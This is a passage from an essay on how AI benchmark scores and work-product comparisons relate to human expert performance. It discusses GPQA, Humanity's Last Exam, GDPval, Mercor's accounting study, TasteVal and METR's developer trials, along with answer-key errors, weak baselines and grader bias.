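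Developers nearly always report results on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 questions, so neither 65% nor 74%, which come from all the questions the researchers collected, is the right baseline for a model's published score. A question entered Diamond only if both checking experts got it right, or one did and the other made a clear mistake. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, it also had to be one that at most one of the three outsiders answered correctly. The experts scored 81% on Diamond, but the selection inflates that score. Because at least one of the two experts had to get each question right, their average could not fall below 50%. OpenAI later recruited other PhD-level experts, who scored 70%. This is probably the fairest baseline, because their answers were not used to select the questions. Yet Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a widely used page of model scores,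 still gives 65% as the experts' accuracy.

The table compares the scores of people and models on the same 198 questions. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab compiled the human scores, and the model scores come from Vals AI, Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

| Who answered the Diamond questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Skilled people from other fields, with web access | 22% |
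| Claude 2 (July 2023) | 35% |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 47% |
| Experts recruited by OpenAI | 70% |
| o1 (late 2024) | 73% |
| GPQA's own experts | 81% |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 96% |

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) likewise dates the crossing to about a year after GPQA appeared. Vals AI no longer tests new models on GPQA Diamond because so many score above 90%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 96.4% in Epoch AI's own test in October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *GPQA*.

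### Humanity's Last Exam

As models came to answer nearly all the questions on existing tests correctly, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected harder ones. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, Humanity's Last Exam. It has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects, with 41% in mathematics. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the questions, partly for a share of $500,000 in prizes. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in a hummingbird.

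Contributors had to try each question on leading models. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed if at most one answered it correctly. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees then narrowed these down and helped the contributors improve them.

On *Humanity's Last Exam*, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8% in early 2025. By August 2026, the best score on the 2,158 questions without images was 55.5%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*.

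The article gives no score for people, so "expert level" here means that experts wrote the questions. GPQA's skilled outsiders did badly one field away from their own, which suggests that no single expert would come close to 55% on this exam. But a specialist in bird anatomy might well beat every model on the questions about birds. The exam therefore supports the claim that models know more than any individual across all subjects, but it doesn't show whether they know more than each specialist in their own field.

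Phan and colleagues write that a high score on their benchmark would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". This limit is sensible because in research someone has to choose the question, and often nobody can check the answer for years.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

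GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are unusually careful. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how benchmarks are usually made. The researchers began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They searched titles and abstracts for benchmarks of language models, used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, and had 29 experts judge the rest. The experts kept 445 papers and answered questions about each paper's benchmark, covering what it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers drew from it.

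Almost every benchmark had at least one weakness. About a fifth of the papers never defined the ability in question, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% relied partly on questions that happened to be available, such as old exams. The reviewers' example is AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers.

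Only 32.4% of the papers, about 144, compared models with a human baseline, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. A developer who claims to have surpassed people on one of the other 300 benchmarks has to find the human score elsewhere. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately well. The review is also based on what researchers reported, so a badly documented benchmark may still rank models correctly.

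### Answers in the training data

AI researchers call training on a test's questions and answers contamination, and the clearest evidence of it comes from programming. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix a bug described in a real report from a public software project. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which models had to name the faulty file from the report alone. The models named the right file far more often for projects in the benchmark than for other projects, which suggests that they had memorized the benchmark projects. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommends that developers stop using this popular version of the test because of contamination.

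GPQA's questions have been public since 2023, so recent models may have been trained on them. The GPQA scores that developers report mostly match those from Epoch AI's own tests of the same models. This suggests that the developers report their scores honestly, but it isn't evidence against contamination, since both sets of tests used the same questions.

Humanity's Last Exam has a private test set, which would reveal a model that does well only on public questions. Newly written problems serve the same purpose, and models have done very well on some of them, including the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Memorised answers therefore can't explain most of the progress since 2023, though they may explain part of a model's score on an old public test.

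### Wrong answer keys

Expert questions are hard to write and check. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of the answer keys in MMLU, an older and easier exam on 57 subjects, are wrong. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI had to correct much of its own research-level mathematics benchmark.

Humanity's Last Exam did not require reviewers to verify every solution. After outside researchers claimed that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong, Phan and colleagues organised their own review of chemistry, biology and health, in which experts disputed about 18% of the answers. Their figure for the whole public set is 15.4%. The gap between 30% and 18% depends partly on procedure, since the 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed.

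In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They passed 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. A correction could be to the wording, the answer or only the worked solution, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If the whole rise came from those questions, they would make up roughly a quarter of the exam. However, the team used models to help find and fix errors, so some corrections may favour the answers models tend to give.

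Errors of this kind usually have little effect on rankings, because they lower every good model's score by about the same amount. Epoch AI's corrections raised all the models' scores but barely changed their order. These errors have more effect on claims about a system's absolute level of performance, especially near the top of the scale.

### Why a nearly perfect score hides differences

Suppose the answer key is wrong for 10 of the 200 questions on a test. Someone who knows every correct answer would lose those 10 and score 95%. A good expert might miss six of the other 190 but make the same mistakes as the question writers on six of the 10 with wrong keys, and so also score 95%.

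| Test-taker (all figures invented) | Right on the 190 sound questions | Matches the key on the 10 faulty ones | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good expert | 184 | 6 | 95% |
| Someone who knows every answer | 190 | 0 | 95% |
| System that has memorised the key | 190 | 10 | 100% |

If a share *w* of the answer keys is wrong, the score is (1 − *w*)*p* + *wm*, where *p* is the test-taker's accuracy on sound questions and *m* is the share of faulty questions on which the answer matches the key. Knowledge can raise *p* only to 1 and doesn't help anyone match a wrong key, so it can raise the score only to 1 − *w*. If 5% of the keys are wrong, an expert who answers every sound question correctly gets 95%, and so does a system that can also solve problems no living chemist has solved. Correcting the keys would raise the limit to 100%, but the two would still score the same because the expert can already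 answer every question on the test.

GPQA Diamond has probably reached this point. LabIndex reports that Epoch AI estimates about 8% of the benchmark's 198 questions, or about 16, may be invalid. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% means its answers matched the key on about 191 questions. Even if it answered all of the roughly 182 valid questions correctly, it must have matched the key on about nine invalid ones.

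A model that scores above the ceiling set by a benchmark's flawed questions has not necessarily memorised the answers. GPQA's creator describes a physics question with a badly phrased premise and an error in one formula, and says a physicist could still tell which option the writer intended. He expects that models improve above the ceiling partly by getting better at predicting question writers' mistakes. That is a real skill, but not one that employers look for in a chemist.

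### Baselines with hardly anyone in them

Some of the best-known human scores come from very few people, or none. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's collection includes a 90% score for experts on MMLU, which the test's makers estimated without giving anyone the whole exam. The human baseline for a test of visual reasoning comes from three volunteers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one doctoral student in computer science scored 40%, and one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%, so whether a model scoring 60% did better than a human would depend on which of the two it was compared with.

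Motivation also affects human baselines. MMLU's figure for average people, 34.5%, comes from online crowd workers, who may have had little reason to spend long on a question about law or virology. GPQA's bonuses addressed this problem well. A weak baseline matters less when the gap between humans and models is large. The experts OpenAI recruited might have gained several points with more time or better pay, but they are unlikely to have gained the 26 points that now separate them from the best model.

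### Questions that somebody has to fail

Benchmark makers often keep a question because certain people got it wrong, which lowers those people's scores on the final benchmark. In GPQA, people from outside the field scored 34% on all the questions but 22% on the Diamond subset, which is worse than guessing. Their Diamond score was lower because the researchers had removed the questions that two or more of them got right, including by luck.

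The same thing happened to the models that screened Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI's o1 was one of them, so its 8% on the finished exam came largely from questions it had failed the first time and got right on another try. Phan and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into small changes in scores near zero. The low scores of early 2025 were a poor measure of how far models trailed experts, because the exam left out most of what models could already do.

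Keeping only the questions that every model fails also favors questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempted questions had wrong keys and that the models failed all of them. Then 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that passed the screening, or 27%, would have had wrong keys before any human reviewed them. This would explain why so many of the exam's answers are disputed even though it had so many qualified contributors.

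Screening is still useful because it leaves a fair, if unusually difficult, set of questions for new models that were not used in it. The rise in their scores from 8% to above 50% is real progress on questions that earlier models could not answer.

### Abilities in a different order

Even a perfect exam score might not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person, because the machine may lack other skills that people with high marks usually have. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter make this argument in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (University of Sydney, 2026). A language model that passes the bar exam can answer legal questions correctly, but may be unable to counsel a nervous client.

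Suppose exam marks and laboratory skill have a correlation of 0.7 among chemistry graduates. If a graduate's mark is two standard deviations above average, the best guess for their laboratory skill is 1.4 standard deviations above average (0.7 × 2). The correlation reflects how chemistry graduates learn. Nobody has measured it for language models, and a model could have the highest mark in the country without any laboratory skill.

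Knowledgeable models are often poor at recognising when they don't know something. Phan and colleagues asked models to state how confident they were in each answer. GPT-5 got 25% of the questions right, and its stated confidence typically differed from its actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points. A specialist who was this bad at recognising their own guesses, even within their field, would soon lose colleagues' trust. Few exams test for this skill because few specialists lack it so badly.

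A short test may not show how well an AI handles long tasks. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on AI research tasks in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. When both had 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents used 2024 models, and newer ones handle long tasks much better.

Riemer and Peter go too far when they conclude that an exam measures only an AI's performance on that exam. Models that did well on GPQA also do well on other graduate-level science questions, and models that did well on programming tests have become useful to programmers. Test results are connected to performance at work for AIs too, but that connection has to be established separately because it can't be inferred from research on people.

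### Putting people on the models' scale

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind have developed a way to rank AI models that have never been tested on the same benchmarks. They assume that each AI model has one general ability, *C*, and each benchmark has one difficulty, *D*. In this kind of statistical model, the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong AI models from weak ones. An AI model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The researchers then find the values that best fit all the known scores.

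The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to this scale by treating each group as if it were another model.

| Group or model | Estimated ability |
|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performers | 4.53 |

On this scale, models passed domain experts in 2025, and the Lab projected that they would reach top performers around October 2027. The scale is attractive because it replaces a vague phrase with a position, but very little data supports the human positions. The domain experts' position of 2.54 depends on three figures from the list of technical tests: the two expert scores on GPQA Diamond and the MMLU figure, which was estimated rather than measured. The committees' position uses the rate at which finance experts agreed with one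 another as if it were a test score. The top performers include the mathematics medallist and the best player on a geography test, who are unlikely to be equally good at any one task.

The assumption of a single ability is a bigger problem. The Lab left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense. With those included, average people scored above domain experts, because average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people and were hard for models, while the experts had taken science exams. The scale measures what is difficult for models, which differs from what is difficult for people. The Lab acknowledges that reaching the expert level on it does not mean a model can replace experts at work.

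### What makes scores rise together

A single scale works as well as it does because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. This correlation is the best general argument for benchmarks, because if scores reflected only memorised answers and the quirks of each test, a model's chemistry score would be a poor predictor of its law score.

Model size could be a less flattering explanation for the pattern. In a school with pupils aged 6 to 16, reading scores and running speed rise together because older children are better at both. A statistician who looked only at the scores might conclude that reading and running depend on one talent. Larger language models could likewise score better on different tests even if those tests don't measure one shared ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, argues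 that the effect of size has misled earlier researchers.

Psychologists usually infer a few hidden abilities from many test scores, allowing for error in each score. Their method leaves out a language model's size, so the main "ability" it finds in language models largely reflects size. Computer scientists' rival method also summarises many scores as a few numbers, but it treats the scores as free of error. Kearns combines the two in a statistical model where size influences abilities, and abilities influence test scores, which also contain error. On results from a public leaderboard, this combined model fitted the data better for its complexity than the psychologists' method, and it predicted scores on tests not used to fit it better than the computer scientists' method.

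This approach is an advance in separating an ability from the test that measures it. It assumes that a few abilities account for many scores and that researchers know each model's size, which the leading companies usually keep secret. Because it predicts benchmark scores from other benchmark scores, it can't show whether any of those scores predicts good work in a laboratory or a law firm.

The evidence that high benchmark scores predict usefulness on other tasks comes mostly from experience. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, Greg Burnham, who leads its work on benchmarks, points to software, where models that did well on tests became useful on tasks unlike the test questions. He suspects that companies had trained them on many more kinds of task than outsiders can see, which would make the prediction less impressive but still correct. His colleague Tom Adamczewski is more cautious.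 In 2020, he would have expected AI that could answer questions like GPQA's to have much larger effects on the economy than had appeared by the time models got half of them right.

Both are probably right. Rising benchmark scores have been a good sign that models would soon become more useful, but they have poorly predicted how much more useful, or at which jobs.

### What a high score establishes

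Burnham claims only that a model that does well on GPQA can solve self-contained, graduate-level science problems of the same sort, which is hard to dispute. Unless the models memorised answers, a score of 96% on GPQA Diamond means that the best ones solve such problems more accurately than the PhD-level specialists who tried the same questions. The models do this in biology, physics and chemistry, whereas each specialist answered questions in only one field. They are also quick, with GPT-5.6 Sol taking about a minute per question in Vals AI's tests.

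For a biologist with a chemistry question and no chemist nearby, this is a large and practical gain. It is also a real case of AI outperforming trained specialists on well-posed questions. GPQA cannot show whether models also exceed the best specialists, because nobody has tested a group of them on it and the top models miss only about seven questions.

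## Comparisons with professionals on real work products

Most professional work has no answer key. Two lawyers can write different memos on the same question, both good, and the usual way to judge a memo is to show it to another lawyer. AI companies now test models in a similar way, by giving a model and a professional the same assignment and comparing the finished work. These assignments are far closer to representative tasks than exam questions are, but the results often depend on the judges' tastes.

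### GDPval

The best-known test of this kind is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), named after gross domestic product. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Within each sector, OpenAI chose occupations whose workers earn the most in total and work mainly on computers.

Professionals wrote the tasks from their own work. They had at least four years' experience in the occupation, and 14 on average. OpenAI accepted fewer than a tenth of applicants. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the work the professional produced, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or drawing. The professionals estimated that a task takes about seven hours on average. Each task went through at least three reviews to check that it was realistic and that someone else in the occupation could do it with the material provided.

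For 220 of the tasks, other people in the occupation read the request and its files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. A single comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. OpenAI's models could search the web and run code, and the researchers used Claude through its ordinary app so it could create files. The grading was not perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

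At launch, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The later figures in the table come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026).

| Model | Comparisons with a professional that it won or tied |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
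| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

By April 2026, the professionals were winning fewer than one in six comparisons against the best model. Margondai and colleagues wrote that year that the professionals still won most comparisons, which had been true of the 2025 models. Small differences between models' scores mean little. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scored below the ordinary GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI offers it for harder and more exacting work.

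The result tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September model, do not include GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs an adapted version that ranks models against one another using Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings gives each model's expected share of wins. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so its work would win about 44% of direct comparisons between them. It took about half as many steps per task, which may explain the lower rating. These ratings don't measure how either model compares with a professional.

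### How far the graders agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, and it averaged 71%. If graders chose at random and never called a tie, agreement would average 50%.

If two graders agree 71% of the time, a single grader may be wrong in about 18% of comparisons. This estimate assumes that one piece of work in each pair really is better, that nobody calls a tie, and that each grader independently picks the better piece with probability *q*. Two graders then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 0.71 when *q* is about 0.82. Under these assumptions, a system whose work was better on every task would win only about 82% of comparisons, and one whose work was always worse would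 still win about 18%.

Random errors by graders pull every result towards 50%, so GPT-5.5's 84.9% may be close to the highest score this kind of test can give. This estimate is rough, because the 84.9% includes ties and graders may agree more or less often about newer models. It also assumes that graders make independent mistakes, which the web designers in Dooskin's study did not. If GDPval's graders share a mistaken taste, they will agree on the wrong answer, and extra grading will not reveal the error.

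### Whom the models beat

GDPval compares each model's work with one professional's version. A person drawn at random from a group ranks, on average, in the middle of it (see the best-of-*n* calculation in the opening section). OpenAI selected the professionals for their experience and recognition, so they are probably better than their occupation as a whole, but both criteria are weak guides to performance.

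A high win rate against professionals does not show that a model exceeds the best of them. If graders never made mistakes, a system that always produced work at the 85th percentile of a profession would win 85% of comparisons with randomly chosen members but lose every comparison with the top 15%.

OpenAI could learn much more by having ten professionals do each task, which would show whether the same people kept winning. If they did, the best of them would be a much more demanding comparison group. If the winners changed at random from task to task, the test would measure luck or the graders' tastes more than skill.

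### Twelve accountants

Accounting tasks often have right answers, so judging the work doesn't depend on taste. In October 2026 the company Mercor published a study in which 12 licensed accountants and several AI models did the same month-end work. The accountants averaged about five and a half years' experience. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that they worked through four scenarios. In each, they searched a company's files for the relevant figures, did the calculations and handed in a table of results.

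The accountants averaged about 37%. Their scores on single tasks ranged from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. It cost $0.21 for each scoring criterion it met, compared with $10.35 for the accountants. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the models' scores left no room for improvement.

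The lead over these accountants is too large to be luck, and Opus 5 beat all 12 of them. The best of 12 accountants drawn at random would be expected to rank near the 92nd percentile. Its perfect record in 20 attempts is less conclusive than it looks, because a system that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of matching it. The test also had only four different tasks, which Mercor had simplified from a longer benchmark.

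The scoring probably makes the difference in skill look larger than it is. The tasks started out as attempts to defeat AI models, so they contained many easily missed requirements, and one missed number could ruin much of the answer. If a task has ten such requirements and missing any one spoils the result, someone who catches each 90% of the time succeeds on only 35% of tasks (0.9¹⁰), while someone who catches each 99.5% of the time succeeds on 95%. The strict scoring is defensible because accounts with a wrong number are wrong, but a score of 35% doesn't mean that someone is a bad accountant.

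Barton reports that the people who wrote the tasks expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-career accountant 55%. The participants' 37% is consistent with that, so there is no sign that they were unusually weak. Mercor did not test mid-career or senior accountants, and the participants had no colleagues to ask and no previous experience with the company whose books they were closing. Mercor sells evaluations and training data to AI developers and so gains from attention to its tests, although Barton is frank about the study's limits and writes that accountants are not replaceable on this evidence. The study supports the fairly narrow claim that AI now finds and combines figures in a set of files more accurately than junior accountants working alone.

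### Choosing experiments in machine learning

LabBench scored agents against a laboratory's own decisions, so the agents could not surpass the scientists. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) removes this limit by running the experiments. It sets eight problems in machine learning, such as choosing which documents to train a small language model on. The researcher, who may be a person or an AI, describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, always the same one, writes the code, runs it and reports the result, and the researcher then plans the next experiment. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip, and the final score comes from test data the researcher has never seen.

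The human baseline came from 24 people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The participants could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results, but they could use the same AI coding agent as the models. At least two people attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline.

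Jaffe and Sherburn measure how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the best expert ends with a certain score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.30 over six attempts per problem, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. A run cost an average of $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

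The best of two people drawn at random ranks, on average, at the 67th percentile. If each of the 24 experts attempted one problem, there were three per problem on average, and the best of three ranks at the 75th percentile. So, on average, a quarter to a third of comparable researchers would outrank the baseline. If the field's best researchers need half as much computing as the baseline did, the multiplier against them would be only about 1.15. But the comparison is strict on the model in one respect, because it compares the model's typical run with the best human run.

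The way computing time is counted tends to exaggerate the lead of whichever side wins. The side that finishes with the lower score is counted as having used the whole budget, even if it stopped improving halfway through. An expert who reached a final score after 20 hours and then made no progress would count as having needed 40, and a model that also reached that score after 20 hours would get a multiplier of 2. The rule applies equally when the human finishes ahead, so it doesn't favour AI in general.

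TasteVal is nevertheless one of the best comparisons of AI with experts so far. The problems were new, both sides had the same budget, and a measured outcome decided the result. If judges had scored experimental method instead, they might well have preferred the humans. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The experts also tended to change one thing at a time.

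Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 final submissions by AI models and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either. Most of them combined known methods, and 8% made a structural change to a known method.

The main doubt is whether these eight problems represent machine-learning research. Each had a quick, reliable score, and someone else had already chosen the question. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule from Claude Opus 5 on four of the problems, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the fall could be chance, and the experts never tried the harder version, so it isn't clear they would have done better.

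### What graders prefer

GDPval has no measured outcome like TasteVal's, so it relies on graders' preferences to track quality. The 2025 results suggest that these preferences track it only partly. Graders preferred Claude Opus 4.1 overall, which was particularly good at layout and appearance, although GPT-5 was particularly good at following instructions and calculating correctly. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a longer set of standing instructions, which told it to check its formatting and avoid unnecessary words, graders' preference for its work rose by 5 percentage points, even though the instructions added no knowledge of law or nursing.

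Clients can reasonably care about how a slide deck looks, but comparisons can mislead when graders notice appearance and miss serious mistakes. A missing clause in a supply contract, for example, may not matter until the supplier goes bankrupt three years later. Suppose an AI's contracts contain such a flaw 20% of the time and a lawyer's 10% of the time, but graders never notice the flaws and prefer the AI's drafting 80% of the time. The AI would win 80% of comparisons, even though its clients would be twice as likely to receive a flawed contract.

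Length can mislead graders too. A longer report looks more thorough, and a grader may not have time to check an extra ten pages. GDPval's graders spent over an hour on each comparison, but the work they were judging would have taken a professional most of a day.

Graders may also fail to recognise work that is better than their own. A club player comparing two chess moves will sometimes prefer the worse one because the reason for the better one lies several moves beyond what the player can calculate. Playing out the game eventually exposes this mistake, but a grader who rejects an unusual but excellent business plan never finds out. Such errors would lower a superhuman system's score, so preference tests can underestimate AI performance as well as overestimate it.

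Using an AI as the judge adds another bias. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to imitate GDPval's graders. It agreed with them 66% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another, but less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers.

The same bias weakens the AI judge's verdict in the Harvard comparison of AI and human peer reviews. The judge preferred the AI reviews, possibly because their style resembled its own. The former journal editors' verdict doesn't have this problem, but an editor cannot easily check a criticism without redoing some of the analysis.

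A paper's authors are in some ways the best judges of its reviews, because they know the work and can tell which comments made them change something. But they also have a reason to favor gentle reviews. Researchers could avoid relying on anyone's taste by inserting known errors into manuscripts and counting how many each reviewer found and how many false alarms each one raised.

### Freelance projects

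The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compared each AI agent's files with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

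The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many submissions were incomplete, contained files that would not open, or were too poor to sell. In the same autumn, the best model on GDPval, which also used real professional work and human judges, matched or beat professionals in nearly half of comparisons, a rate about 19 times higher.

The choice of work explains much of this gap. The freelance projects took several times as long as GDPval's tasks and often involved 3D models, animation or sound, which the agents of 2025 handled badly. Within GDPval, too, models won most often on tasks that take a person less than two hours and did steadily worse on longer ones. Models have improved greatly since then, so the 2.5% is a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. But the contrast shows that a win rate on one collection of tasks reveals little about performance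 on another.

A low score on a hard benchmark is not evidence that people are ahead, either. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests professional work in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology, and the best model scored 12% in November 2026. The test has no human baseline, so models could be far behind specialists or well ahead of them. Specialists can also score low, as Mercor's accountants did when they scored 37% on tasks from their own profession that had been simplified for them.

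### Code that passes the tests

Unlike most professional work, code can be tested automatically to see whether it works. The people who maintain the project then decide whether to accept it. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks use only the automated tests.

In early 2026 METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench to review 296 contributions written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the contributions that had passed the tests. They objected to code that broke something else, failed to fix the underlying problem or did not meet the project's standards. METR's estimate allows for the fact that maintainers can be inconsistent and fussy, since they also rejected some human-written code that the projects had accepted.

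The comparison is a little unfair to the agents because they had one attempt, whereas a human contributor whose code is rejected usually receives comments and tries again. Some of the objections would have taken only minutes to fix, and newer agents may well draw fewer. Even so, when agents of that generation scored 60% on the benchmark, maintainers would have accepted closer to 30% of their submissions.

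### Does AI make good developers faster?

METR also measured speed, in a trial published in July 2025. 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by about 20%.

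The trial involved few people, and their detailed knowledge of their own projects left AI less to add. Its most lasting finding may be that skilled people misjudged the effect of a tool they had just used. Surveys in which professionals say they are satisfied with AI are therefore weak evidence that it has improved their work.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% faster to 9% slower. The estimate for newly recruited developers, about 4% faster, was also uncertain. Both figures probably understate the speedup, because some developers refused to join so they wouldn't have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted it. This is similar to the selective labels problem in bail decisions.

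These trials measure people who use AI, so they don't show whether AI alone writes better software than the developers do. They also show that AI's ability to solve programming problems can take a while to become useful to someone who already knows the project thoroughly.

### Winning the task and doing the job

In GDPval, as in most of these comparisons, people do part of the work before the model starts. The professionals who wrote the requests gathered the files, decided what was needed and described the finished product. Graders rated 89% of the requests as well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested shorter instructions, on average 42% as long, that left out details such as where to find a figure or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse with these, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better at filling routine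 gaps and asks questions when the answer could change the result. This is the right skill to train, but the original GDPval tasks hardly test it.

Clients also leave out things they don't know they should mention. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, includes a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that both dates would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It didn't mention that she would lose the break if she sold after the end of August 2027, because an owner must have lived in the property for two of the previous five years. A good adviser would have mentioned the deadline, but a test that scored only the answer to her question would have marked the agent correct. Surge AI sells evaluation and training services to AI developers, and one example cannot show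 how often agents make such mistakes.

A win rate also counts a narrow loss the same as a disaster. When other professionals reviewed GPT-5's losses, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or worse, and about 3% as catastrophic, such as work that insulted a customer or gave a dangerously wrong diagnosis. Catastrophic failures were therefore at most 2% of all GPT-5's work. But a firm that handles a thousand cases a month could not accept 20 catastrophes, however good the other 980 were. Patwardhan and colleagues did not rate the professionals' own losing work in this way, so such a firm lacks the comparison it most needs, which is whether GPT-5 fails catastrophically more often than professionals do.

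If nobody can tell in advance which pieces of work are bad, someone has to check them all. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task takes if a professional asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the work alone if the draft isn't good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)·*H*

Here *M* is the model's working time, *R* the time to review the draft, *w* the share of drafts that are good enough, and *H* the time a professional needs without AI. On average *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109 minutes. For GPT-5, *w* was 0.39, and *M* was about 4.5 minutes because the model was about 90 times as fast as a professional. The expected time is therefore about 360 minutes, which makes the whole process only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI.

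If the other figures stayed the same and 84.9% of drafts were good enough, as GPT-5.5's score might suggest, the process would be 2.3 times as fast. Even if every draft were good enough, it would be only 3.6 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes. Reviewers would probably get quicker with practice, and the estimate leaves out the checking that a professional's own work usually needs, so the real gain could be larger. The big time savings would come only when people trusted the model enough to stop reviewing most of its work, which requires evidence about rare, serious failures.

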